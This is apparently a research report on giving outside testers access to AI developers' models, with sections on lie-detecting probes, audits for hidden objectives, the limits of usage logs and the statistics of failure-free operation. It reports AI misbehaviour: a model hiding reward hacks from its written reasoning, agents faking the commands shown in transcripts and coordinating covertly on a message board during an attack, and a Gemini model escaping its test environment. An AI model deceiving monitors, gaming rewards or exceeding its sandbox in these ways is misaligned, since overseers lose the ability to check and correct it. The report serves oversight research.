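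Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can object to them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, belongs to a tier whose members need approval to publish, according to Reuters.

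A separate METR project at Anthropic shows that the public may see little of the evidence even when an evaluator has seen a lot. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers to speed up too. This is a plausible reason, and METR published a table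 of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But another expert who doubted METR's reasoning would have very little evidence to check it against.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

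Outsiders can get access to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, without seeing the weights themselves. Apollo can send queries to checkpoints and read the reasoning and rewards recorded during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR can sample outputs from checkpoints of a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Comparing checkpoints is useful even without white-box access. If a late checkpoint behaves deceptively in a test and an earlier one doesn't, the testers know roughly when the change occurred and which part of the training to examine.

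Goodfire is the clearest exception to the lack of white-box access, because its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some findings. It has the deepest technical access of the assessors, but its work is also the most obviously a service to OpenAI.

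Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive, manipulate or cheat. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will see raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure is a very small burden on OpenAI, and readers will at least know what access Transluce lacked.

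Apollo's six researchers have four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

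Critics soon pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that it does not have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI also approves individual members of some teams. The company can reasonably screen people who will enter its offices, but it could easily abuse that power.

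How much the missing access matters depends on the task. Transluce can judge the quality of a written test without reading anyone's messages. Someone checking whether staff follow the company's safety rules would want those messages more than the weights. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether staff follow the rules.

### Legal requirements

Most of this access is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A university group that wants to test a model cannot invoke this power itself.

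California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents, but it doesn't require them to give outside testers access. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting requirement, because it covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

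Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presented its four assessments as part of keeping that pledge. Some bills in Congress would require audits of frontier developers. Until such a law passes, an American developer can largely choose who inspects its models and what they see.

### Examining the internals without taking a copy

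The simplest way for a developer to arrange a supervised inspection is to bring the tester to its own machines, which protects the weights from copying but takes up staff time. A company that can host six people can't host every group that wants to visit. The host also controls how fast visitors can work. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first limited the researchers' AI analysis to 40 million tokens a minute, but had raised the limit to 400 million by their last visit.

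Another option is an interface that returns activations along with the model's answer. Many more testers could use it, and from anywhere. But an interface that returned every activation would soon let testers work out the weights. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with unknown weights a and b, and a tester can see what goes in and what comes out. Inputs of 8 and 1 give 3, and inputs of 4 and 1 give 1, so 8a + b = 3 and 4a + b = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4a = 2, so a is 0.5 and b is −1. A layer of a large model has thousands of inputs, so the tester would need thousands of equations, but a computer can collect and solve them.

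The company can guard against this by returning less. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token conversation generates about 1.3 gigabytes of activations. The average of one layer's activations over the whole conversation takes up only 16 kilobytes. That reveals much less about the weights and may be enough for some tests. But the company has to decide in advance which layer to return, and a tester looking for something unexpected may need a different one.

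Testers can also send their code to the model instead of bringing the activations to their own computers. The developer runs the program beside the weights and returns only a short result, such as the share of lies it detected. If results are limited to 10 megabytes a day, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take almost 550 years. The limit doesn't protect the architecture, whose description might fit on a few pages, so someone still has to check what the program does and what it sends back. These checks slow exploration, because a tester who notices something odd may have to wait for approval before running the next program. The developer also learns what the tester is looking for.

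With any of these methods, the tester relies on the developer to run the right model and report the results honestly. Secure hardware can reduce this reliance. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, and can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. The tester can compare a fingerprint of the weights in that statement with the fingerprint of the model the developer says it has released. If they match, the tester knows the results come from that model, without seeing the weights. The hardware can also hide the tester's questions from the developer.

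Such a system is harder to set up than an ordinary server, and both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer. A fingerprint of the weights also does not cover the system prompt or the rest of the product. To show that a test applies to what customers use, the company would have to produce the same kind of signed statement for the servers that run the whole product.

### How much more can a tester find?

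Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access in experiments published in November 2026. They simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task using whatever information the auditor receives. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it could use, and the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

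In one task, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap. If a model gives one group of loan applicants an average approval score of 0.60 and another group 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. For this kind of audit, a regulator would do better to ask for more queries than for the weights.

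The other two tasks required the probe to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The probe gives each answer a score for how suspicious it looks, and Goyal and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two dishonest answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The dishonest answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a dishonest answer with an honest one, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses.

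A company could cheat an auditor by reporting the model's answer to a different question. For example, a bank asked how its model treats a rejected applicant could return the model's decision on a similar applicant it accepted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, replacing each true answer with the answer to a nearby input that the classifier put in the opposite class with similar confidence. A probe for detecting the swaps did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50) when given only the question and the reported decision, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because the decision alone doesn't show which input it belongs to.

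Internal information helped here. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the earliest layer carries details about the input that later layers have lost, so it can show that the answer belongs to someone else. Even with all this information, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, well short of reliable. A dishonest company could also try to fake the activations, though it would have to make many numbers consistent with each other. An auditor might do better by comparing the reported decisions with letters that real applicants received, if it could get them, but the experiment didn't test this.

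For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. They used transcripts that other researchers had collected, in which a system prompt instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. They trained the probe on between 100 and 3,000 transcripts to classify whether the model's reply was a lie. Its input included the user's question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

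| Training transcripts | No hidden layers (AUROC) | One hidden layer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With activations from the last hidden layer (the one just before the output), averaged over the reply, 100 transcripts worked slightly better than 3,000 without them. Adding each further layer improved the result by 0.01 or less. An interface that returned a few kilobytes per conversation would therefore have supplied nearly all the benefit without exposing the rest of the network.

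Results varied widely between models around these averages. Using the text of the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also unusual in that deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for the missing activations. A rule that granted auditors one layer because one was enough for Llama could give too little access to those testing another model.

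The probes did much worse on lies unlike those in their training. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on that kind, no better than guessing. On these lies, the probe did slightly worse with hidden layers than with a summary of the output probabilities. Training on more transcripts also tended to reduce performance on new lies. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned to recognise signs that someone had instructed the model to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason.

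This is a serious problem for safety testing, because nobody has a labelled collection of the lies that testers most want to catch. A score of 0.98 on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that white-box access would let testers catch a model that deceives its developer without being told to. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 10% of honest replies. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 9,990 honest replies, so less than 1% of the flagged replies would be lies. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

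The study also leaves out some of the main uses of white-box access. Its probes read the audited model's activations but could not fine-tune the model, use its gradients or change its activations mid-computation. They also could not choose each query based on the last answer, an ability the researchers mention as a possible extension. Auditors who could do these things might find more with the same access, so the results are a lower bound on what each level of access can achieve.

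### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, a goal the model would not readily admit. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong, because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface, and it failed.

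The game that Goyal and colleagues cite is evidence that access matters, but it does not show which kind of access made the difference. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. Some of the training documents described the flaws that the model was exploiting, so a team that searched them could find a direct clue without examining the model's activations. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the training data would have required another team with the data and an interface but no weights. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. An auditor negotiating with a developer may want to ask for the training data as well as the weights, especially if the developer is more willing to share one than the other.

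Later comparisons found a smaller advantage, or none, from looking inside a model. Goyal and colleagues report that in earlier research on detecting deception, probes that read activations had only a weak advantage over methods that read text. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the earlier game, gave an AI agent different sets of auditing tools and had it investigate 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or being secretly loyal to a country, and would not confess to it when asked directly. Tools that examined the internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, and the most effective of these used another model to write a wide variety of prompts.

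Part of the reason was that the agent used the output of some tools poorly. A tool could produce good evidence when the researchers tested it alone and still fail to improve the agent's conclusions. So the result partly reflects the agent's skill, and a better investigator might learn more from the same activations. The hidden behaviours were also of a kind that a broad search can find. A model that defers too readily will do so in many conversations, and someone who sends it hundreds of varied prompts will probably notice. The same approach is much less likely to find the one string of characters that triggers a backdoor.

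## What do logs leave out?

A tester who can't think of the right prompt may hope that some user has already sent it. Companies hold records of far more conversations than any tester could invent, but a log leaves out some of what happened. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to match a month's invoices to her company's payments. A year later, an analyst judges the agent's safety from a table with one row per task. Information can disappear or change at every step between the bookkeeper's request and that table.

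### Tasks that users keep to themselves

Suppose the bookkeeper receives 80 domestic invoices a month and 20 in foreign currencies, and the agent correctly matches 95% of the domestic ones but only 60% of the foreign ones. At first she gives it all of them, and it gets 76 + 12 = 88 out of 100 right. After a few months of correcting its mistakes, she starts doing the foreign invoices herself. The success rate in the log rises from 88% to 95%, although the agent has not improved.

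An analyst who saw the success rate climb might credit the developer with an improvement when users had only kept back their harder tasks. The analyst could also mistake a falling rate for a decline in the system when users had come to trust it and given it harder work. To avoid both mistakes, the analyst would need to know which tasks people kept back, and the agent's log doesn't contain them. It also lacks tasks nobody has tried yet, such as those of a hospital that signs up next year.

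### What the company stores

The bookkeeper's row in the log may never reach the analyst. Her employer's contract may forbid the supplier from studying the employer's data, or the supplier may delete all records after a fixed number of days.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a study of when in training Gemini models acquire their safety-related habits, used 50,000 random prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. The researchers anonymised the prompts and removed personal details. Because the sample left out paid use, it could easily miss a fault that appears mainly in the long, repetitive jobs that businesses pay for.

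Removing personal details protects users, but it can also remove the evidence of a failure. Suppose the agent puts one supplier's bank account number on another supplier's payment. If a privacy filter replaces every account number with the same marker, the wrong payment looks identical to a correct one. Summaries can hide failures too. If a company let analysts see only topics raised by at least 100 customers, they would not see a problem that affected only 40 bookkeepers.

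Faulty software can also damage a record before anyone filters it. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults in gateways, the programs that pass requests between an application and several companies' models. In one, two processes read the same conversation's saved history at the same time. The first adds a bookkeeper's instruction to ignore the March invoices and saves the result. The second, still working from the old copy, adds a different message and saves over the first version, erasing the instruction. If the model later includes the March invoices, an analyst who reads the saved history will see nothing wrong.

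The gateway reported success on every request during the fault. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because models scored unexpectedly badly on their test of consistency in long conversations.

### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Even a perfectly stored log records what followed only from the action the system took. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 1,000 loan applicants and lends to everyone the model approves:

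| | Repaid | Defaulted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved (600)** | 570 | 30 | 0 |
| **Rejected (400)** | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The bank knows that 95% of its 600 approvals were right, but not how many of its 400 rejections were, because it never lent to those people. If all 400 would have repaid, the model made 570 correct decisions out of 1,000, or 57%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it made 970, or 97%. A longer log doesn't narrow this range, even with a million applicants in the same proportions.

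The bank can't safely assume that rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same 5% rate as approved ones, because the model rated them as riskier and the bank is trying to find out whether that rating was right. A better method than relying on the log alone is to run an experiment by lending to some of them anyway. If the bank picks 40 of the 400 at random and 10 default, it can estimate that about 100 of the 400 would have defaulted. The model's accuracy would then be about 67%, though an estimate from 40 loans is rough.

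Safety records also leave out what would have happened if the system had acted differently. When a chatbot refuses a question about mixing cleaning products, the log can't show whether an answer would have prevented an accident or caused one. When a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to delete a file, the log doesn't show whether the deletion would have done harm. A company that reports 200 blocked actions as 200 prevented accidents is assuming that every one of those actions would have caused an accident.

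### Failures that raise no alarm

Few analysts can read every row of a log, so most start with those that a program or an unhappy customer has flagged. Several 2026 studies looked at unflagged failures.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which sent summaries to its owner. In one incident, a fault saved an error page where the assistant expected to find news. The language model turned the error messages into an industry report about a crisis at Hugging Face, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. None of the system's 4,286 automated tests failed.

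Wu documented 22 such incidents over eight weeks. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of them. If the owner had deleted records after 30 days, the log would have held nothing from before the longest failure or from its first half.

The 70% figure applies only to failures that escaped the automated checks, because Wu selected only those. They all come from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified them without independent reviewers. The figure also excludes any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study.

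*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) took a broader sample from court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. Of 36 incidents that outsiders could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One collection of public cases includes Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip under a policy that did not exist. A log of that conversation would show a polite question and a confident answer, but not that the answer was wrong.

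Bajaj's full set of 50 incidents includes synthetic composites, but the 53% figure excludes them. Public incidents are still an unrepresentative sample, because a failure reaches a court or a regulator only if someone discovers it and, usually, if it matters to somebody. We therefore can't tell from either study what share of all AI failures are silent. But both give good reason not to assume that a system hasn't failed just because its log shows no alarms.

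Flags can also pick out rows that contain no failure. Google DeepMind used AI graders to search its 50,000 free-tier records for bad behaviour, and warned that many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms. An analyst can correct for both false alarms and missed failures by reading the flagged rows and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose a program flags 100 rows out of 10,000. The analyst reads all 100 and finds 30 real failures, then reads 500 random unflagged rows and finds 2. At that rate, the 9,900 unflagged rows would contain about 40 failures, more than the flags caught. An estimate based on two cases is uncertain, but without the sample the analyst would have reported only 30 failures.

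### When the model's account of itself changes

Much of what outside testers read is the model's written reasoning, and training can change that reasoning without making the model behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026 to introduce a new model, gives a clear example. The example involves reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that returns the answers a test expects without calculating them.

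Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning, so the model could do better by not mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
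|---|---|
| How often hacking-related terms appeared | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% measures the fall in the use of certain words, not the fall in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period early in training, and that this number later rose by 26% to 1,260, in line with the features of its solutions. It would have mentioned 888 shortcuts at first and 801 by the end, a fall of only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459. An analyst who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was probably cheating more.

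These totals are only illustrative, because features associated with hacking are an imperfect count of hacks. In a comparable run from after Google removed the reasoning from view, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall, although it is only one comparison. The reasoning was still of some use at the end, because it mentioned nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts.

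Google could detect the change because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. An outsider who received only the reasoning couldn't have checked it against the solutions, and would also have needed to know how Google trained the model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that those monitors stay useful. The policy is sensible, but outsiders can't confirm from a log that Google follows it.

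Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

Agents with enough access can falsify a record more directly. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. Some therefore learned to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

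### Who picks the transcripts

An outside tester usually sees only the logs the developer hands over. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which show a serious failure, and gives a tester 500 of the other 9,900. The tester finds no serious failures and can't tell this sample from one produced by a system that never has them.

A developer can also skew a sample without meaning to hide anything. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. These helped in working out how the attack happened, but they were a poor basis for estimating how many agents had joined in, because such a search mostly returns transcripts from agents that did.

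After the researchers raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that used the main message board. This set could include agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. It still left out most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, so it could not show how the omitted agents behaved.

Wijk and colleagues then checked the transcripts against a second record, the board itself. They drew 100 messages from it at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A tester without a second record could at least ask for a numbered list of all transcripts and choose which to read,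 though the developer could still leave some off the list.

Developers also decide which incidents outsiders hear about. In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, a contractor. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google notified the companies but thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure, because they had caused no harm. Google also said the model had stopped each time it identified the target as real, but outsiders would need the transcripts to check this.

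### Which version the log describes

The analyst's table may also mix several systems under one name. Suppose it has 9,000 rows from an old version of the bookkeeper's agent, which failed 1% of the time, and 1,000 from a new version, which fails 5% of the time. That makes 90 + 50 = 140 failures in 10,000 rows, or 1.4%. This rate is correct for the table but far below the current agent's 5%. If each row recorded the model's version and configuration, the analyst could separate the two versions.

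Outside customers often don't know when a model's version has changed. Bajaj lists unannounced updates by a model's supplier as a distinct type of failure. Pandey and Singh also include unannounced changes in behaviour in their scheme, but found no case with good enough evidence to add to their catalogue. That doesn't show such changes are rare. A customer who notices different answers usually can't go back to the old version to find out why.

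Even when outsiders know that a model has changed, the change can prevent them from properly checking an earlier result. A reader of *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wanted to repeat its test of Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had already deprecated that model, so the reader used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. A different result could have meant either that the original finding was wrong or that the newer model behaved differently.

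### What logs show well

Logs record real work, including the irrelevant detail that testers find hard to imitate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In a typical test, the model is given a few sentences describing the situation and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In their realistic version, the news appears in a cheerful company email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody asks the model anything. They argue that the model's answer in the test is unlikely to be a good guide to what it would do in the realistic version, though they call their evidence preliminary. A workplace log can show what an agent did after receiving such an email.

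A log also shows who the users are and what they rely on the system for. If the bookkeeper's colleagues have started asking the invoice agent for tax advice, the developer may learn of it only from the log of their conversations. A tester who had read the product's description would probably have tested the agent only on invoices.

Logs are most valuable for finding harms that nobody thought to test for. In Wu's review of 15 incidents, the assistant's automated checks had prevented none, and someone had to notice each failure in real use before anyone could write a test for it. Once Wu knew what had gone wrong, new checks could stop the same fault from returning in 87% of cases.

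The agents' message board was discovered in a similar way. In early July 2026, agents sent so much traffic to OpenAI's internal store of software packages that the store broke down, which led to a security investigation. Agents had been leaving messages for one another there, later by creating folders named with the messages. Few testers would have thought to look for that, but the records contained tens of thousands of examples.

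## How much failure-free operation would show that a system is safe?

When a log contains nothing as conspicuous as the agents' message board, a developer may offer it as evidence that the system is safe. A long record without failures is evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 uses without a failure, so 100 clean uses are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Its chance of completing 300 is only 4.9%, so after 300 clean uses a tester can exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

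The limit for any n is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for groups of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications or who have not yet had a disaster of their own.

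| Clean uses in a row | Failure rate they exclude | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Three million test queries would be an enormous evaluation, but a service with 100 million uses a day handles that many in 43 minutes. Heavier traffic doesn't help with the last column because, if use is steady, T days without a failure rule out only rates above 3/T failures a day, however many uses there are each day. Ruling out a rate of one failure a day therefore takes three days without a failure, and ruling out one a year takes three years.

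The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure would cause. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that decides one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car must then crash less than once in 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence by test driving, the company would need to drive 300 million miles without a crash.

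The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that never fails would get through three million uses without a failure, but more often than not, so would one that fails once in five million. Adding limits together also exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. Suppose a tester looks for 20 kinds of failure in three million uses and finds none. The limit for each kind is one in a million, so the 20 limits add up to 20 in a million. But the limit for all 20 kinds together is still one in a million, because the record contains no failure of any kind.

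### What can break the calculation

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule requires independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. For the rule to apply to a safety log, somebody must also have noticed every failure.

Uses of an AI system are often not independent. Three million uses might come from 1,000 customers who each ran the same job 3,000 times. If a job's success depends only on how the customer set it up, the log contains only 1,000 independent observations. The tester can then rule out a fault that affects more than 0.3% of customers, which is a much weaker result than ruling out a fault that affects more than one use in a million.

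The probability of failure also changes over time, so failure-free uses from before a new model or tool was introduced can't simply count towards the total. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The rates often varied more while one model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

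Many failures raise no alarm, and the limit has to allow for this. If monitoring catches one failure in ten, a use fails visibly with probability p/10, and the upper limit on p becomes 30/n. Three million apparently clean uses then exclude only a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. If monitoring cannot catch a certain kind of failure at all, a log of any length gives no limit on its rate.

### Billions of records, and someone to read them

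Three million uses is a small number for a large developer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, one day without failures would exclude a failure rate above about 1.2 in a billion, and a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. The company has more than enough data, but it lacks a reliable way to tell which messages went wrong.

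Suppose a log of a billion conversations contains 1,000 real failures, and the company's detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. That produces about a million false alarms, so roughly one flagged conversation in a thousand is a real failure. Reading every flagged conversation at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of one person's working time. A rich company could afford that for one kind of failure, but not easily for dozens, and many failures take longer than a minute to recognise.

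A stricter detector produces fewer false alarms but misses more failures, and the company will struggle to find out how many. In a log of 10,000 rows, an analyst could estimate the number by reading a random sample of the unflagged rows. If the detector misses 100 of the 1,000 failures in the larger log, however, those 100 are scattered among about 999 million unflagged conversations, and an analyst reading at random would go through ten million on average before finding one. The company can plant known failures in the log and count how many the detector catches, but this measures its performance only on failures like the planted ones.

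Reviewers can get more from the same effort by choosing which records to read. Ji and colleagues divide the records into groups and check more of them where the uncertainty is greatest. Suppose 90% of an assistant's conversations are routine and contain errors 1% of the time, while 10% concern law and contain errors 30% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 legal conversations. Under their formula, the best number of checks for a group is proportional to the square root of (share × error rate × (1 − error rate)). Here, that assigns about 600 of the 1,000 checks to the legal group. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, their program begins with a rough guess, updates it after an expert checks a record, and uses the result to choose the next record. This works well when failures are fairly common in some recognisable group. If only one record in a million contained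 a failure, experts would have to check a very large number before the results showed where to look.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A log of the current model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about its successor. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to address this by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their predictions with what happened after each release.

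OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a prediction of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in only 11 of the 20 categories. They did better when the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is when accuracy matters more, and were the more accurate method in 8 of 11 such categories.

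Williams and colleagues identify two remaining problems. The replay has to include enough conversations, and an audit has to spot the failures in them. "Calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, illustrates both. The automated audit would have discovered the behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product.

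The rule of three applies to a replay as well as to a log, because the replayed inputs come from ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that the rarest behaviour it could expect to measure occurs in 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replayed conversations.

Outsiders can also use the method, with public conversations in place of private logs. When OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too rough to certify a system, but accurate enough to show that one kind of misbehaviour is a hundred times as common as another.

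### Testing where failures cluster

Most runs in a random test cover situations the system handles easily. Suppose 1% of the roads a self-driving car drives on have sharp bends, and it crashes on 2% of those and never on the others. Its overall crash rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000. A tester who picks roads at random needs 5,000 runs on average to see a crash, while one who tests only sharp bends needs 50.

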